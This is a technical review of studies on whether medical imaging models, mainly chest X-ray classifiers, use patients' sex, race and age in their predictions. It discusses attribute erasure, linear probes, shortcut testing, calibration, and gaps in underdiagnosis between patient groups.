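Kim and colleagues ran an erasure test on chest X-ray embeddings for 24 patient attributes. These were age, sex, race, body-mass index and 20 conditions from the diagnosis codes in hospital records, such as heart failure, diabetes and depression. Sex and race can therefore be compared with attributes that have an obvious medical connection to the diagnosis. They used 230,697 frontal X-rays of 60,518 patients from MIMIC-CXR. The 10 findings to be detected included pleural effusion, edema (fluid in the lung tissue), pneumonia and an enlarged heart. For each finding, they kept only the images whose reports clearly affirmed or denied it, which left between 12,448 and 81,015 images.

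The main analysis used six frozen backbones, none of them trained on MIMIC-CXR. Four were trained on general image collections, one on biomedical images with text, and one, a DenseNet-121, specifically on chest X-rays.

For each combination of backbone, finding and attribute, the researchers trained a linear head to detect the finding and measured its AUROC. They then residualized the attribute out of the embeddings and trained a new linear head on the result. They used the drop in AUROC from the old head to the new one to measure how much prediction depends on the attribute. With 24 attributes, 10 findings and six backbones, they obtained 1,440 drops. The table gives averages over findings and backbones.

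| Attribute | AUROC of a linear probe | AUROC lost after removal | Rank by loss, out of 24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart failure | 0.774 | 0.018 | 1 |
| Atrial fibrillation | 0.775 | 0.015 | 2 |
| Age | (55.5% of variance explained) | 0.012 | 3 |
| Race (Black or White) | 0.83 | 0.0015 | 14 |
| Sex | 0.942 | under 0.001 | 21 |

Probes read sex more accurately than any other attribute with two values, yet removing it barely worsened the model's predictions. Removing heart failure, which was harder to read, worsened them at least 18 times as much. Across the 22 attributes with two values, probe accuracy and the effect of removal had a rank correlation of about 0.5, but the attribute that probes read best was not the one that mattered most by this measure.

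### Why the losses follow the odds ratios

The strength of the association between each attribute and each finding was a better guide. Kim and colleagues measured it with the odds ratio, which is the odds of the finding among patients with the attribute divided by the odds among patients without it. A ratio of 1 means no association. They used the absolute value of the ratio's logarithm, so ratios of 2 and 0.5 count as equally strong associations.

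This number alone explained 50.6% of the variance in the 1,440 losses. The slope was 0.029, so doubling the odds ratio was associated with an extra loss of about 0.020. Among the attributes with two values, probe accuracy explained only another 0.6%. Heart failure fits the pattern well, because a failing heart enlarges and lets fluid build up in and around the lungs, and several of the findings describe these changes.

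Kim and colleagues attribute the small losses from removing sex and race to these attributes' weak associations with the findings. This explanation works for sex, where the logarithm of the odds ratio averaged 0.091, but less well for race. The average for race was 0.237, slightly more than the 0.226 for age, yet removing age caused a loss eight times as large. Part of the reason may be that they split age at the median to calculate its odds ratio but removed age in full, so the ratio understates how much age matters. They also note that race is associated with only a few of the findings, largely through other illnesses. Only about a fifth of the patients in the race comparison were Black, which limits how much race can change an AUROC calculated over all patients.

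Stronger associations went with larger losses within nine of the ten findings. The exception was atelectasis (partial collapse of a lung), where 97% of the usable images were positive. The size of the effect was less consistent than its direction. When the researchers predicted the losses for each finding from a regression fitted to the other nine, their predictions were more accurate than a constant guess for only six of the ten.

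The six backbones ranked the 24 attributes in nearly the same order, with a rank correlation of at least 0.969 for every pair, and knowing which backbone produced a loss did not help to predict it. Kim and colleagues conclude that the ordering reflects the data more than the network, although with six backbones they could have missed an effect of the backbone accounting for up to about 2% of the variance. Their conclusion is reasonable, but the six backbones were not independent trials because they shared the same patients, labels and odds ratios.

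There is also a mathematical reason to expect losses to follow odds ratios, whether or not any head uses the attribute. After residualization, every linear head gives the two groups the same average score, so it scores patients in the sicker group too low relative to patients in the other group with the same diagnosis.

He and colleagues worked out what this costs. Let β be the difference in prevalence between the groups, and let Φ be the cumulative normal distribution. Choose x so that Φ(x) is the head's AUROC among patients of the same group. If scores are normally distributed with equal spread, and erasure does not affect the ranking within groups, the AUROC for comparisons across groups becomes

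Φ((1 − β)x) for sick patients from the sicker group against healthy patients from the other

Φ((1 + β)x) for sick patients from the healthier group against healthy patients from the other

In the MIMIC-CXR sample, the effusion rates are 27% for White patients and 16% for Black patients, so β is 0.11. If the AUROC within each group is 0.80 and a fifth of the patients are Black, the AUROC is 0.773 for one kind of cross-group pair and 0.825 for the other. Pairs of the first kind are about twice as common, so the overall AUROC falls.

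| Original head | AUROC before removal | AUROC after removal and retraining | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores race | 0.800 | 0.797 | 0.003 |
| Uses race as well as possible | 0.805 | 0.797 | 0.008 |

The head in the second row raises White patients' scores just enough to reflect their higher prevalence of effusion. Even this ideal use of race adds only 0.005 to AUROC, and more than a third of the resulting loss would have occurred anyway. The average loss of 0.0015 that Kim and colleagues found for race is smaller than either figure in the table, but it covers ten findings whose average association with race was much weaker than this one. Heads that ignore race would be expected to show a loss that small, but it would be hard to distinguish from the loss for heads that use race moderately, because using race changes AUROC so little.

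He and colleagues checked their formula on celebrity photographs, using 85 pairs of facial attributes such as smiling and high cheekbones. The strength of the association alone accounted for 41 to 53% of the variation in the cross-group part of the loss, depending on the backbone. The full formula, using only measurements made before erasure, accounted for 92 to 96%. The two studies measure association differently, so it may be a coincidence that the 50.6% for chest X-rays falls between 41 and 53%. Such a regression cannot show that heads use the attributes with high odds ratios, because erasing those attributes would cause a loss whether or not the heads use them.

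### What a retrained linear head can show

Williamson, Gilbert and colleagues (2020), in *A general framework for inference on algorithm-agnostic variable importance*, distinguish two things people mean when they call a feature important. One is how much a particular algorithm relies on it. The other is how much predictive accuracy would be lost if the feature were unavailable and the best possible predictor were built from everything else. If V is the measure of accuracy, f the best predictor with the feature and f₋ the best one without it, importance in the latter sense is

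V(f) − V(f₋)

Neither f nor f₋ has to resemble a deployed model. Kim and colleagues trained a new head after each removal, so their losses are close to this second kind of importance, restricted to linear heads. The original head may have relied on race even if the new one gets the same accuracy from age or kidney disease.

A model relearned without one feature can easily use a correlated feature in its place. In simulations, *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation* (2019) found that importance measures based on this kind of relearning assign less importance to two features as the correlation between them rises. Race in hospital data has many correlates, so a small loss in performance from removing it is not surprising, even if the original head gave race some weight.

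The signs of heart failure on an X-ray overlap with findings such as edema and effusion, so subtracting everything that varies with heart failure also removes some of the evidence for those findings. Removing heart failure, atrial fibrillation and age together reduced performance by 0.026, which is 44% less than the sum of the three separate losses, so the separate removals must have taken out much of the same information. Kim and colleagues call their measure associational and say that a positive value does not establish that the model relies on the attribute itself rather than on correlated features of the image.

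The analysis may also be circular, since the X-ray may have helped doctors diagnose the heart failure. The researchers therefore repeated the regression without the five conditions that doctors diagnose partly from chest images. The slope was 0.027, almost the same as before.

These results concern only linear information. After residualization, a small neural network could still predict sex from the embeddings with an AUROC of 0.97 and race with 0.91, both higher than the linear probes achieved on the unaltered embeddings. The difference is probably due in part to the neural network being a stronger probe, but residualization can also add information. In the pneumothorax experiment of He and colleagues, residualizing chest tubes made them easier for a neural network to detect among patients with the same diagnosis, raising its AUROC by 0.066 to 0.142 depending on the backbone.

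In the same experiment, the loss depended heavily on the kind of head. After LEACE, the AUROC for pneumothorax fell from 0.907 to 0.731 with a retrained linear head, but only from 0.918 to 0.897 with a retrained network. Most of the diagnostic information was still in the embedding, in a form that the linear head could not use. This is an extreme case, because chest tubes are far more closely tied to pneumothorax than race is to any finding. But some of the 0.018 lost for heart failure might also disappear with a more flexible head.

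Kim and colleagues also tested nonlinear removal of heart failure, atrial fibrillation, age, race and sex. They expanded each embedding into a longer list of nonlinear features and ran nullspace projection on that list, with a control that removed random directions. The order of the five attributes did not change, and sex and race again had the least effect, which is decent evidence that the order does not depend on the removal being linear. The differences were smaller, however. Sex and race had about a fifth of the effect of heart failure, whereas in the linear test race had a twelfth and sex had less than that. Some demographic information that linear removal misses therefore seems to contribute a little to prediction.

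The use of frozen backbones also limits these findings, because a hospital's model may well have had all its layers fine-tuned for disease detection. When Kim and colleagues fine-tuned one backbone this way, its embeddings varied along far fewer independent directions. They did not establish whether sex and race still contributed little to its predictions.

It is also unclear whether the odds-ratio result would hold at another hospital. The odds ratios and the losses come from the same patients at Beth Israel Deaconess, where 60% of the images were taken with portable machines, mostly used for patients too ill to go to the X-ray department. The researchers know of no other public chest X-ray collection with linked diagnosis codes. They were able to repeat the race test on CheXpert Plus, an expanded release of the Stanford data, and removing race again had almost no effect on performance.

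### Large changes in scores behind small changes in AUROC

A model's scores can change a lot while its AUROC stays about the same, as an earlier study shows. In *Post-hoc Orthogonalization for Mitigation of Protected Feature Bias in CXR Embeddings*, Weber, Ingrisch and colleagues (2023) residualized embeddings of MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert images against age, sex and race together, then retrained linear heads. With Google's chest X-ray foundation model as the backbone, the AUROC for pleural effusion on MIMIC-CXR fell from 0.870 to 0.859. The average AUROC across all findings fell even less for the other two backbones on MIMIC-CXR, and it rose for one of them on CheXpert.

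Before the removal, the Google-based heads gave Black patients effusion scores 0.694 lower, before the sigmoid, than White patients of the same age and sex, which corresponds to half the predicted odds. Afterwards the difference had to be exactly zero, because the heads were linear and Weber and colleagues had residualized the test embeddings against the test patients' own attributes. Eliminating this difference, along with those by age and sex, lowered AUROC by about 0.01.

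The original difference isn't good evidence of the bias Weber and colleagues inferred from it, since they did not compare patients with the same diagnosis. In MIMIC-CXR, the odds of a recorded effusion are about half as high for Black patients, so an accurate head that ignored race would also give them lower scores on average. But the AUROC alone would not have shown the difference.

Erasing attributes can also change error rates a lot. Askari and Golnari erased sex, race and age together from CheXpert embeddings with LEACE, then trained new heads with a hidden layer. AUROC fell by only 0.01 to 0.02, but the gap in underdiagnosis between patients under 40 and the largest age group shrank from 0.167 to 0.054 with the BiomedCLIP backbone and from 0.136 to 0.101 with RAD-DINO. The Black–White gap narrowed from 0.095 to 0.044 with BiomedCLIP, but the confidence interval for that change included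 zero, and the gap barely changed with RAD-DINO.

These results show that erasure can change patients' diagnoses even when AUROC falls by only 0.01 or 0.02. They do not prove that the original heads used age, because linear erasure can bring the age groups' error rates closer even if those heads did not use it.

### Race gaps that removal did not narrow

Kim and colleagues also measured the race gap for each backbone and finding, which is the difference between the highest and lowest AUROC among White, Black, Asian and other patients. They added three backbones that specialise in chest X-rays, which they had left out of the main regression because their training data overlapped with MIMIC-CXR. Across all nine backbones, the gap averaged 0.069, 46 times the average loss from removing race.

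Removing race barely narrowed the gap on the six main backbones, from 0.071 to 0.070, which suggests that the heads' use of race did not cause it. Removing heart failure and atrial fibrillation widened the gap to 0.079, and removing race along with them made no further difference. The researchers suggest that losing information about the heart harms detection more in some groups than in others. Removing heart failure, atrial fibrillation and age widened the sex and age gaps by only 0.0003 on average.

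They conclude that the race gap comes from differences between the groups in how common the findings are and how they look on an X-ray, plus estimation error in the smaller groups. Estimation error may explain more of the gap than they suggest. The four groups' AUROCs, averaged over findings and backbones, ranged from 0.752 to 0.767, a difference of only 0.015. The reported gap of 0.069 is much larger because the best and worst groups were picked separately each time, and a group needed only 30 images to be included. The difference between a maximum and a minimum can't be negative, so chance variation inflates it. For the same reason, a confidence interval that excludes zero (0.027 to 0.183) is little evidence of a real race gap.

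The unchanged AUROC gap between groups is good evidence that removing race linearly won't equalise their AUROCs. It is weak evidence about whether the model uses race in its predictions, because a head that shifted every Black patient's score by the same amount would not affect the AUROC within any group.

### Race in models of breast density

Mammography offers a comparison between backbones trained on one racial group and on two, which chest X-ray studies mostly lack. In *Generalisable deep learning method for mammographic density prediction across imaging techniques*, Khara, Trivedi and colleagues (2024) trained networks to sort mammograms into the four standard categories of breast density, from almost entirely fatty to extremely dense. Dense tissue is not a disease, but it raises the risk of cancer and makes tumours harder to see. The data came from 23,057 women at four Emory hospital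 sites.

The researchers trained one network only on data from Black women, another only on data from White women, and a third on data from both. They then froze each backbone and trained a new final layer to tell Black from White women. For comparison, they trained another network to classify race from the start.

| Training of the backbone | AUROC for race | Density accuracy, Black women | Density accuracy, White women | Density accuracy, Asian women |
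|---|---|---|---|---|
| Density, Black women only | 0.808 | 81.6% | 82.5% | 82.6% |
| Density, White women only | 0.828 | 80.2% | 82.0% | 81.7% |
| Density, both groups | 0.792 | 81.9% | 83.0% | 82.2% |
| Race | 0.951 | – | – | – |

Probes could predict race from the single-race backbones as well as from the mixed one, or slightly better. This agrees with what Glocker and colleagues found for a chest X-ray model trained only on White patients, and it is strong evidence that features useful for judging density in anyone also carry race information. Learning race could have helped the mixed network predict density, because density differs between the groups. In the test set, 52% of White women's studies fell into the two densest categories, compared with 41% of Black women's. That difference is too small to explain the probes' success, since the recorded density category alone would predict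 race with an AUROC of only about 0.57.

The dedicated network scored 0.951, so the images contain much more race information than the probes recovered from the density backbones. Training on density either discarded some of this information or left it in a form that a linear layer cannot read.

Khara and colleagues go further, saying their findings "provide confidence that racial information is not utilised" in predicting density. Besides the probes, they cite similar accuracy across groups and plots of the embeddings, which showed a clear gradient for density but no visible clusters by race. The accuracy figures are the strongest evidence. The network trained only on Black women did about as well on White and Asian women as on Black women, so a network can predict density well without having had the chance to learn how it varies with race.

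The mixed network, however, was trained on both Black and White women, so it could have learned to use race. If it used race a little, it would push borderline cases towards the denser categories for White women and the less dense ones for Black women. Because this matches how the categories are distributed, accuracy might rise slightly in both groups. The mixed network was slightly more accurate than either single-race network on both Black and White women. This is probably because it had about twice as much training data, but Khara and colleagues did no ablation that could rule out a small contribution from race.

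## Evidence that disease models do use demographic information

Kim and colleagues found that removing sex or race barely lowered AUROC. But AUROC is an insensitive measure of whether a model uses this information, and their backbones were frozen, so training could not adapt them to use race or age. Researchers who trained whole networks on disease labels, or who compared error rates, have found more signs that models use demographic information.

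### Networks that encode more have larger gaps

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, trained 3,456 DenseNet-121 networks on MIMIC-CXR, all starting from weights learned on everyday photographs. They trained one network for each combination of four labels ("no finding", effusion, pneumothorax and cardiomegaly, an enlarged heart), four attributes (sex, race, age, and sex and race combined), six training methods, 12 training settings and three random seeds.

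After training, the researchers froze each backbone and measured encoding by the AUROC of a linear probe. They measured unfairness as the gap between groups in errors that leave sick patients untreated (false positives for "no finding" and missed cases for the diseases). The gaps reached 30 percentage points between patients aged 18 to 40 and those aged 80 to 100.

Networks that encoded an attribute more strongly tended to have larger gaps. The table gives the correlations for five of the 16 combinations of label and attribute.

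| Label | Attribute | Correlation between encoding and gap |
|---|---|---|
| No finding | Age | 0.82 |
| No finding | Sex and race | 0.81 |
| Cardiomegaly | Age | 0.81 |
| Effusion | Race | 0.71 |
| Pneumothorax | Sex | 0.59 |

All five are statistically significant, although, judging by the p-values, each rests on only about 24 to 34 networks. Yang and colleagues conclude that medical imaging AI "leverages demographic shortcuts", but they also write that a model that encodes demographic information is not necessarily unfair, because it may not use that information. In *Study reveals why AI models that analyze medical images can be biased*, the university's own account of the research, Trafton writes more cautiously that the models "may be using" such shortcuts.

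The caution is justified, because a training setting that makes a network more sensitive to disease could raise both the encoding and the gap even if the network doesn't use age. Suppose a network scores effusion purely by how abnormal the lungs look, and effusion looks milder in young patients. Scores have a standard deviation of 1 in each group and average 0 in healthy patients. In a poorly trained network, they average 0.5 in young patients with effusion and 1 in old ones. In a better network, both averages are twice as high. With the threshold at 1, the poor network misses 69% of the young patients with effusion and 50% of the old ones, a gap of 19 points. The better network misses 50% and 16%, a gap of 34 points. Age is also easier to predict from the better network's scores, with an AUROC of 0.76 among patients with effusion, compared with 0.64 for the poor network.

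Nobody has shown that this happened on MIMIC-CXR. Yang and colleagues left out networks with a disease AUROC below 0.7, which removes the worst ones, but the remaining networks may still differ in quality.

The correlation is also absent in some other settings. In *Subgroup performance analysis of adaptation strategies for chest X-ray foundation models*, Gupta, Stanley and colleagues (2026) attached disease heads to different layers of a frozen RAD-DINO backbone. The early layers encoded race most weakly but produced the largest gaps, and across combinations of layers, encoding was not consistently related to fairness. Early layers may be bad at detecting disease, so this does not refute the correlation among fully trained networks, but it does mean that one can't infer a network's fairness from how strongly it encodes race.

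Results for other kinds of image are also mixed. *The Limits of Fair Medical Imaging AI In The Wild* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), the preprint of the MIMIC-CXR study, describes some networks trained on 32,259 skin images and others trained on 6,800 eye photographs. The skin networks encoded sex and age, but their gaps were below 2 points. The eye networks, which looked for damage to the retina, had a gap of 43 points between patients aged 18 to 40 and those aged 60 to 80, and a gap of 3 points between the sexes.

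### Training against shortcuts, and testing at new hospitals

Some of the 3,456 networks were trained with methods meant to reduce unfairness. GroupDRO gives extra weight to whichever group has the worst results, and DANN uses adversarial training to keep a second head from predicting the demographic attribute. For cardiomegaly, ordinary networks had a gap of 20 points between the youngest and oldest groups. Both methods closed this gap while keeping AUROC similar.

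DANN and GroupDRO both closed the gap, but only DANN tries to remove age from the embedding. A smaller gap after training is therefore not specific evidence that the original gap arose because the ordinary networks used age.

Yang and colleagues got more informative results when they ran the networks trained in Boston on five other collections, two from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) in Bethesda and one each from Stanford, Spain and Vietnam. Networks with a high AUROC in Boston generally had a high AUROC elsewhere, but fairness carried over less reliably. In five of the 16 combinations of label and attribute, the networks that were fairer in Boston were less fair elsewhere.

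The researchers then asked how a developer with only the Boston data should choose a network for use at another hospital. Choosing the network with the smallest gap in Boston worked less well than choosing the one whose embedding contained the least information about the attribute. Among the training methods, DANN gave the smallest gaps at the new hospitals. These results would be expected if many networks had learned an association between demographics and disease that was specific to Boston. They are better evidence that networks use demographic information than the correlation within Boston, because greater sensitivity to disease alone would not obviously make a network less fair at another hospital.

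Still, the p-values, some as small as 10⁻¹¹⁷, overstate the strength of the evidence. The comparison covers 42 combinations of dataset, label and attribute, and a rank test on 42 pairs of results could not give a p-value that small. The tests appear to compare 1,000 random resamples for each method, in which case more resampling would shrink the p-values further without adding any hospitals. Only Stanford supplied race labels, so all the study's findings about race at new hospitals come from there. A network that encodes less about race may also encode less about scanners or patient positioning, which could be why it does better at new hospitals.

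A gap between groups can also appear without any change in the network. One network trained at Stanford to predict "no finding" was almost equally accurate for both sexes there. When it was tested in Boston, its false positive rate rose by 3.9 points for women and 0.8 for men, leaving a gap of 3.2 points. Its weights were the same, so the new gap came from differences in the patients, images or labels, but those differences may have exposed a reliance on sex that did no harm at Stanford.

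### A foundation model compared with an ordinary network

Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Risk of Bias in Chest Radiography Deep Learning Foundation Models*, compared Google's chest X-ray foundation model with the DenseNet-121 disease model from their work on encoding. The foundation model was trained on more than 800,000 X-rays, over 700,000 of them from India, to separate normal from abnormal images. Google gives users the model's embeddings but not its weights, so they cannot fine-tune the backbone.

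As in that work, they compared the embeddings of resampled CheXpert patients along the main directions of variation, this time the first three. In the foundation model, 10 of 12 comparisons between sexes or racial groups were statistically significant, compared with 4 of 12 in the DenseNet. The sexes differed significantly in all three directions in the foundation model and in none in the DenseNet.

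They then trained three disease heads on the foundation model's embeddings and measured performance as the true positive rate minus the false positive rate. For "no finding", performance was 6.8 to 7.8% lower for women than the average across all groups. For effusion, it was 10.7 to 11.6% lower for Black patients. The disparities were smaller for the DenseNet.

The backbone with stronger differences in its embedding thus had larger disparities, but the comparison covers only two backbones, and they differ in almost every way. The foundation model was also worse at detecting disease, and much worse at detecting cardiomegaly in every group, so weak disease features could explain the disparities without any use of sex or race. For "no finding", the AUROC was 0.02 lower for women than for men in all four models. The foundation model increased the disparity only at the chosen threshold, where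 the true positive rate was 0.78 for women and 0.82 for men with the DenseNet, and 0.74 for women and 0.83 for men with the worst of the foundation-model heads. Glocker and colleagues acknowledge that freezing the backbone may be part of the explanation.

### Changing how strongly a network encodes age

A better test is to change the encoding deliberately and see whether the errors change with it. Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*, did this by attaching two heads to one backbone, one for a disease and one for age. During training, the backbone's weights θ changed in proportion to

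−(∇L_disease + λ∇L_age)

where each L is the error of one head, ∇L is the direction in which that error rises fastest as θ changes, and λ is a number the researchers choose. A positive λ makes the backbone represent age more clearly, and a negative one makes age harder to predict. At zero, the age head has no influence and the result is an ordinary disease network.

The researchers trained 125 networks, using 25 values of λ with five random starts each. They froze each network's backbone and trained a new linear predictor of age on it. A lower average error, in years, indicated that the network encoded age more strongly. They then calculated the rank correlation between this error and the network's unfairness. If a network carries age information without using it, changing the amount of that information should not systematically change its fairness.

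The measure of unfairness, called separation, uses two curves, one fitted to the true positive rate as a function of age and the other to the false positive rate. Separation is the average steepness of the two curves, ignoring sign. A separation of 0.02 means that the odds change by a factor of e^0.2, or 1.22, per decade of age. For example, the true positive rate might rise from 0.80 at age 50 to 0.83 at age 60.

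The main experiment used the NIH chest X-rays, where patients with effusion were on average 3.1 years older than those without. The researchers also made two other datasets by leaving out some patients. In the biased one, patients with effusion were 11.2 years older, and in the balanced one the two groups were about the same age.

| Dataset | Age difference | Average disease AUROC | Correlation of age error with separation | p |
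|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.1 years | 0.882 | −0.224 | 0.016 |
| Biased | 11.2 years | 0.901 | −0.668 | <0.0001 |
| Balanced | about 0 | 0.883 | 0.116 | 0.22 |

A negative correlation means that networks worse at predicting age were fairer. This correlation was strong on the biased data, and training the backbone to hide age roughly halved the separation while slightly lowering AUROC. This is good evidence that networks learn to use age when it improves their predictions enough. Leaving out patients according to age and diagnosis does not by itself change a given network's error rate among patients of a given age and diagnosis, so the extra unfairness must come mostly from what the networks learned.

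The experiment is also the clearest demonstration that a probe can't detect whether a model uses the information it encodes. Brown and colleagues selected networks from which a probe could predict age about equally well, with an average error of 8.5 to 9.5 years. The networks trained on balanced data had an average separation of 0.0016, while those trained on biased data had an average of 0.0384, 24 times as much.

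Researchers trained networks to detect cardiomegaly on CheXpert and varied how strongly the networks encoded whether a patient was Black or White. Networks that encoded race more strongly had larger differences in error rates between the two groups, with a rank correlation of 0.469. Some were fairer than the ordinary networks and just as accurate, so the ordinary networks' unfairness was not necessary for their accuracy. Of the results discussed here, this is the strongest evidence that race information affects the errors of a chest X-ray model.

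One objection is that training a backbone to hide age also makes it hide signs of disease that are more common in older patients. On the original NIH data, the networks that encoded age less were slightly fairer but also less accurate, and a less accurate network can have smaller gaps whether or not it uses age. Brown and colleagues excluded networks with an AUROC below 0.8, which only partly solves the problem. The objection is weaker for race and cardiomegaly, where greater fairness did not reduce accuracy, though training the backbone to hide race may also have hidden correlates of race, such as how the image was taken.

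The test is also imprecise when applied to individual cases. In a skin-disease model, patients with acne were on average 18.6 years younger than the others. The model encoded age and was much less likely to recognise acne in older patients. Varying the encoding gave a correlation of −0.177 (p = 0.075), and Brown and colleagues concluded that shortcut learning did not seem to be the cause. However, they counted a correlation of −0.224, for effusion on the original data, as detecting a shortcut. The two correlations are statistically indistinguishable, and the verdicts differ because one p-value was below 0.05 and the other was not. Brown and colleagues note that the method detects whether shortcut learning is present in a training setup and does not measure its strength.

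### Images with a planted shortcut

In real X-rays, nobody knows every cue a network might use. Stanley, Souza and colleagues (2024), in *Towards objective and systematic evaluation of bias in artificial intelligence*, avoided this problem by generating 2,002 artificial brain MRI scans, each a deformed version of an average brain. A deformation in the left insular cortex represented the disease. A second deformation elsewhere marked group membership. It was not part of the disease, but it appeared in 70% of the diseased brains and 30% of the healthy ones. The researchers also generated the same brains without the marker and trained identical networks on them, so any additional gap in performance between the groups had to come from the marker.

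With the marker next to the diseased region, the network detected 94% of diseased brains with the marker and 74% of those without it. It also wrongly flagged 27% of healthy brains with the marker and 8% of those without it. The marker widened the gap between the two groups by 22 percentage points for true positive rates and 20 for false positive rates, relative to networks trained on unmarked brains. When the marker was on the other side of the brain, these increases were 17 and 12 points. The networks clearly used an irrelevant group feature that they weren't trained to detect.

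Stanley and colleagues then tried to make the network unlearn the marker, using a method similar to DANN, until a head trained to predict the marker did no better than chance. But gaps of 12 and 16 points remained when the marker was near the diseased region. Reweighting the training examples so that marker and disease were no longer associated reduced the gap to less than 1 point.

The embedding still contained the marker after unlearning, even though one head could predict it only at chance. The disease head still flagged about 73% of the brains with the marker and 33% of those without, so guessing "marker" for every flagged brain would have been right about 70% of the time. A new linear probe could have done at least as well by copying the disease head's weights. An auditor who relied on the head that unlearning had disrupted would have wrongly cleared the model.

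It is uncertain how far this applies to race or age in X-rays. The marker was a distinct local change, and the odds of disease were more than five times as high with it as without it. Race and effusion are much less strongly associated in MIMIC-CXR. *Where, why, and how is bias learned in medical image analysis models?* (2024), which also used artificial brain scans, found that planted biases were encoded throughout the network, but stronger encoding did not necessarily lead the network to use them as a shortcut. When several biases were present, those that changed image brightness had more influence than those that changed the shape of the brain.

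### Erasing age from frozen embeddings

Some gaps in underdiagnosis narrowed when Askari and Golnari erased sex, race and age from frozen embeddings and trained new heads with a hidden layer. The table shows how much higher the underdiagnosis rate was in each group than in its reference group.

| Group and reference group | BiomedCLIP before | BiomedCLIP after | RAD-DINO before | RAD-DINO after |
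|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 40, against 60–80 | 0.167 | 0.054 | 0.136 | 0.101 |
| 40–60, against 60–80 | 0.086 | 0.035 | 0.069 | 0.051 |
| 80 and over, against 60–80 | −0.027 | 0.035 | – | – |
| Black, against White | 0.095 | 0.044 | 0.106 | 0.096 |

For patients under 40, the gap shrank by 0.113 with BiomedCLIP (confidence interval 0.073 to 0.153) and by 0.035 with RAD-DINO (0.027 to 0.042). These intervals come from only three training runs, and Askari and Golnari call them crude. The change for race was inconclusive.

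The original heads may have underdiagnosed young patients because they used age, but linear erasure can also narrow the underdiagnosis gap between young and old patients for a head that uses only information about the lungs. Erasure tends to lower the "no finding" scores of young patients, who are healthier on average, and raise those of old patients. The head is then less likely to label sick young patients as healthy and more likely to label sick old patients as healthy.

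The result for the oldest group fits this explanation. The BiomedCLIP model underdiagnosed patients aged 80 and over slightly less often than those aged 60 to 80 before erasure, and slightly more often afterwards. But a head with a hidden layer might not follow the linear account exactly, and the original heads may still have used age. Erasing age within each diagnosis would help distinguish the two explanations.

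The experiment shows even less about sex. After erasure, a nonlinear probe could still predict sex from the RAD-DINO embeddings with an AUROC of 0.994, compared with 0.998 before. The gap between the sexes was close to zero before and after erasure, so there was no disparity to explain. Erasure was more effective for age, where the nonlinear probe's AUROC fell from 0.820 to 0.561 with BiomedCLIP and from 0.853 to 0.692 with RAD-DINO. The age gap shrank more with BiomedCLIP, which retained less age information, as expected under either explanation.

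### When the use of age is sound medical evidence

A model that uses age may be right to do so. *To do(x) or not to do(x)* (2026), a study of artificially altered X-rays, reports that CheXpert patients with effusion are 63.1 years old on average and those without it 58.7. It cites clinical evidence that age is a cause of effusion, but notes that the difference in averages does not prove this. Three pulmonologists helped draw a causal diagram for *Scaling Generative Foundation Models for Chest Radiography with Rectified Flow Transformers* (2026), which places age, sex and race upstream of several chest findings because all three affect the prevalence of conditions such as heart disease, lung infection and fluid retention.

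Suppose 30% of older patients and 10% of younger patients at a hospital have effusion. An older patient and a younger patient have identical, ambiguous images, of a kind three times as common in patients with effusion as in those without it. The chance of effusion is then 56% for the older patient and 25% for the younger one. A model that gives these figures is calibrated, meaning that its probabilities match how often patients turn out to have the disease. With a threshold of 50%, however, it flags only the older patient, and it will miss every younger patient with effusion whose image looks like this.

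A model that uses age soundly can therefore show the kind of gap that researchers take as a sign of shortcuts. Closing the gap has a drawback, because the model would have to treat probabilities of 56% and 25% alike. Yang and colleagues observed this trade-off. For "no finding", the networks with smaller age gaps in error rates had larger age gaps in calibration, with a correlation of −0.85.

If the same model is used at a hospital where effusion affects 30% of patients at every age, the younger patient's chance is also 56%, and the model's estimate of 25% is too low. Its reliance on age has become a shortcut, even though the model hasn't changed. Prevalence differs widely between datasets. About 39% of CheXpert images are labeled with effusion, compared with 12% of NIH images.

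A model can also misuse age at the hospital where it was trained, by giving it too much weight compared with direct evidence in the image. *Shortcut learning leads to sex bias in deep learning models* describes the same problem with sex in photoacoustic tomography, which forms images from the sound tissue gives off when it absorbs light. Sex is a legitimate factor in most diagnoses, but classifiers relied on it too heavily when their training data exaggerated the difference in disease between the sexes.

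Brown and colleagues propose calling an effect of age a shortcut if it harms fairness without considerably improving performance. By that standard, much of the use of age to detect effusion in the NIH data was a shortcut, because networks trained on balanced data were fairer and had nearly the same AUROC. But the kind of correct adjustment in the example raises AUROC only slightly, so the criterion may label as shortcuts some uses of age that make the probabilities more accurate. Developers who apply it should also check calibration.

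If some use of age is justified, making a model ignore age is the wrong goal. Yang and colleagues suggest matching the model's reliance on an attribute to its true causal effect, which is reasonable but requires knowing that effect. *Robust Mitigation of Age-Dependent Confounding Effects via Sample-Difficulty Decorrelation* (2026) takes a more modest approach, weakening age-linked shortcuts without requiring the model to ignore age. On two radiology datasets, this reduced differences in error rates between ages with little effect on AUROC.

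Race is harder to defend as evidence for a diagnosis. Brown and colleagues regard it as a social construct and think that any use of it in diagnosis is likely to be a shortcut. Yang and colleagues allow that race may affect disease indirectly, for example through socioeconomic status, but point out that such effects vary between places and over time. They leave the choice of whether to use race to whoever deploys the model. For age, that choice also depends on who reads the score. A radiologist who allows for a patient being 85 will count age twice if the model's score already does.

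## Why unequal error rates do not settle whether an attribute is used

Much of the concern about sex, race and age in chest X-ray models comes from one set of error rates. In *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021) trained DenseNet-121 networks separately on MIMIC-CXR, CheXpert and the NIH X-rays, and on all three together. They measured each network's underdiagnosis rate, which is how often it labelled a sick patient's X-ray as clear. On MIMIC-CXR, this rate was higher for women, patients under 20, Black and Hispanic patients, and patients on Medicaid, the US public insurance for people with low incomes. It was also higher for Hispanic women than for White women.

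The groups with more underdiagnosis had less overdiagnosis, meaning that the networks called fewer of their healthy patients sick. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues argued that only selective underdiagnosis fits this pattern, because a network that was just noisier for some groups would make more errors of both kinds. The pattern does rule out noise alone, but it appears whenever one group's scores are higher than another's relative to a common threshold, which can happen even if the network does not use group membership.

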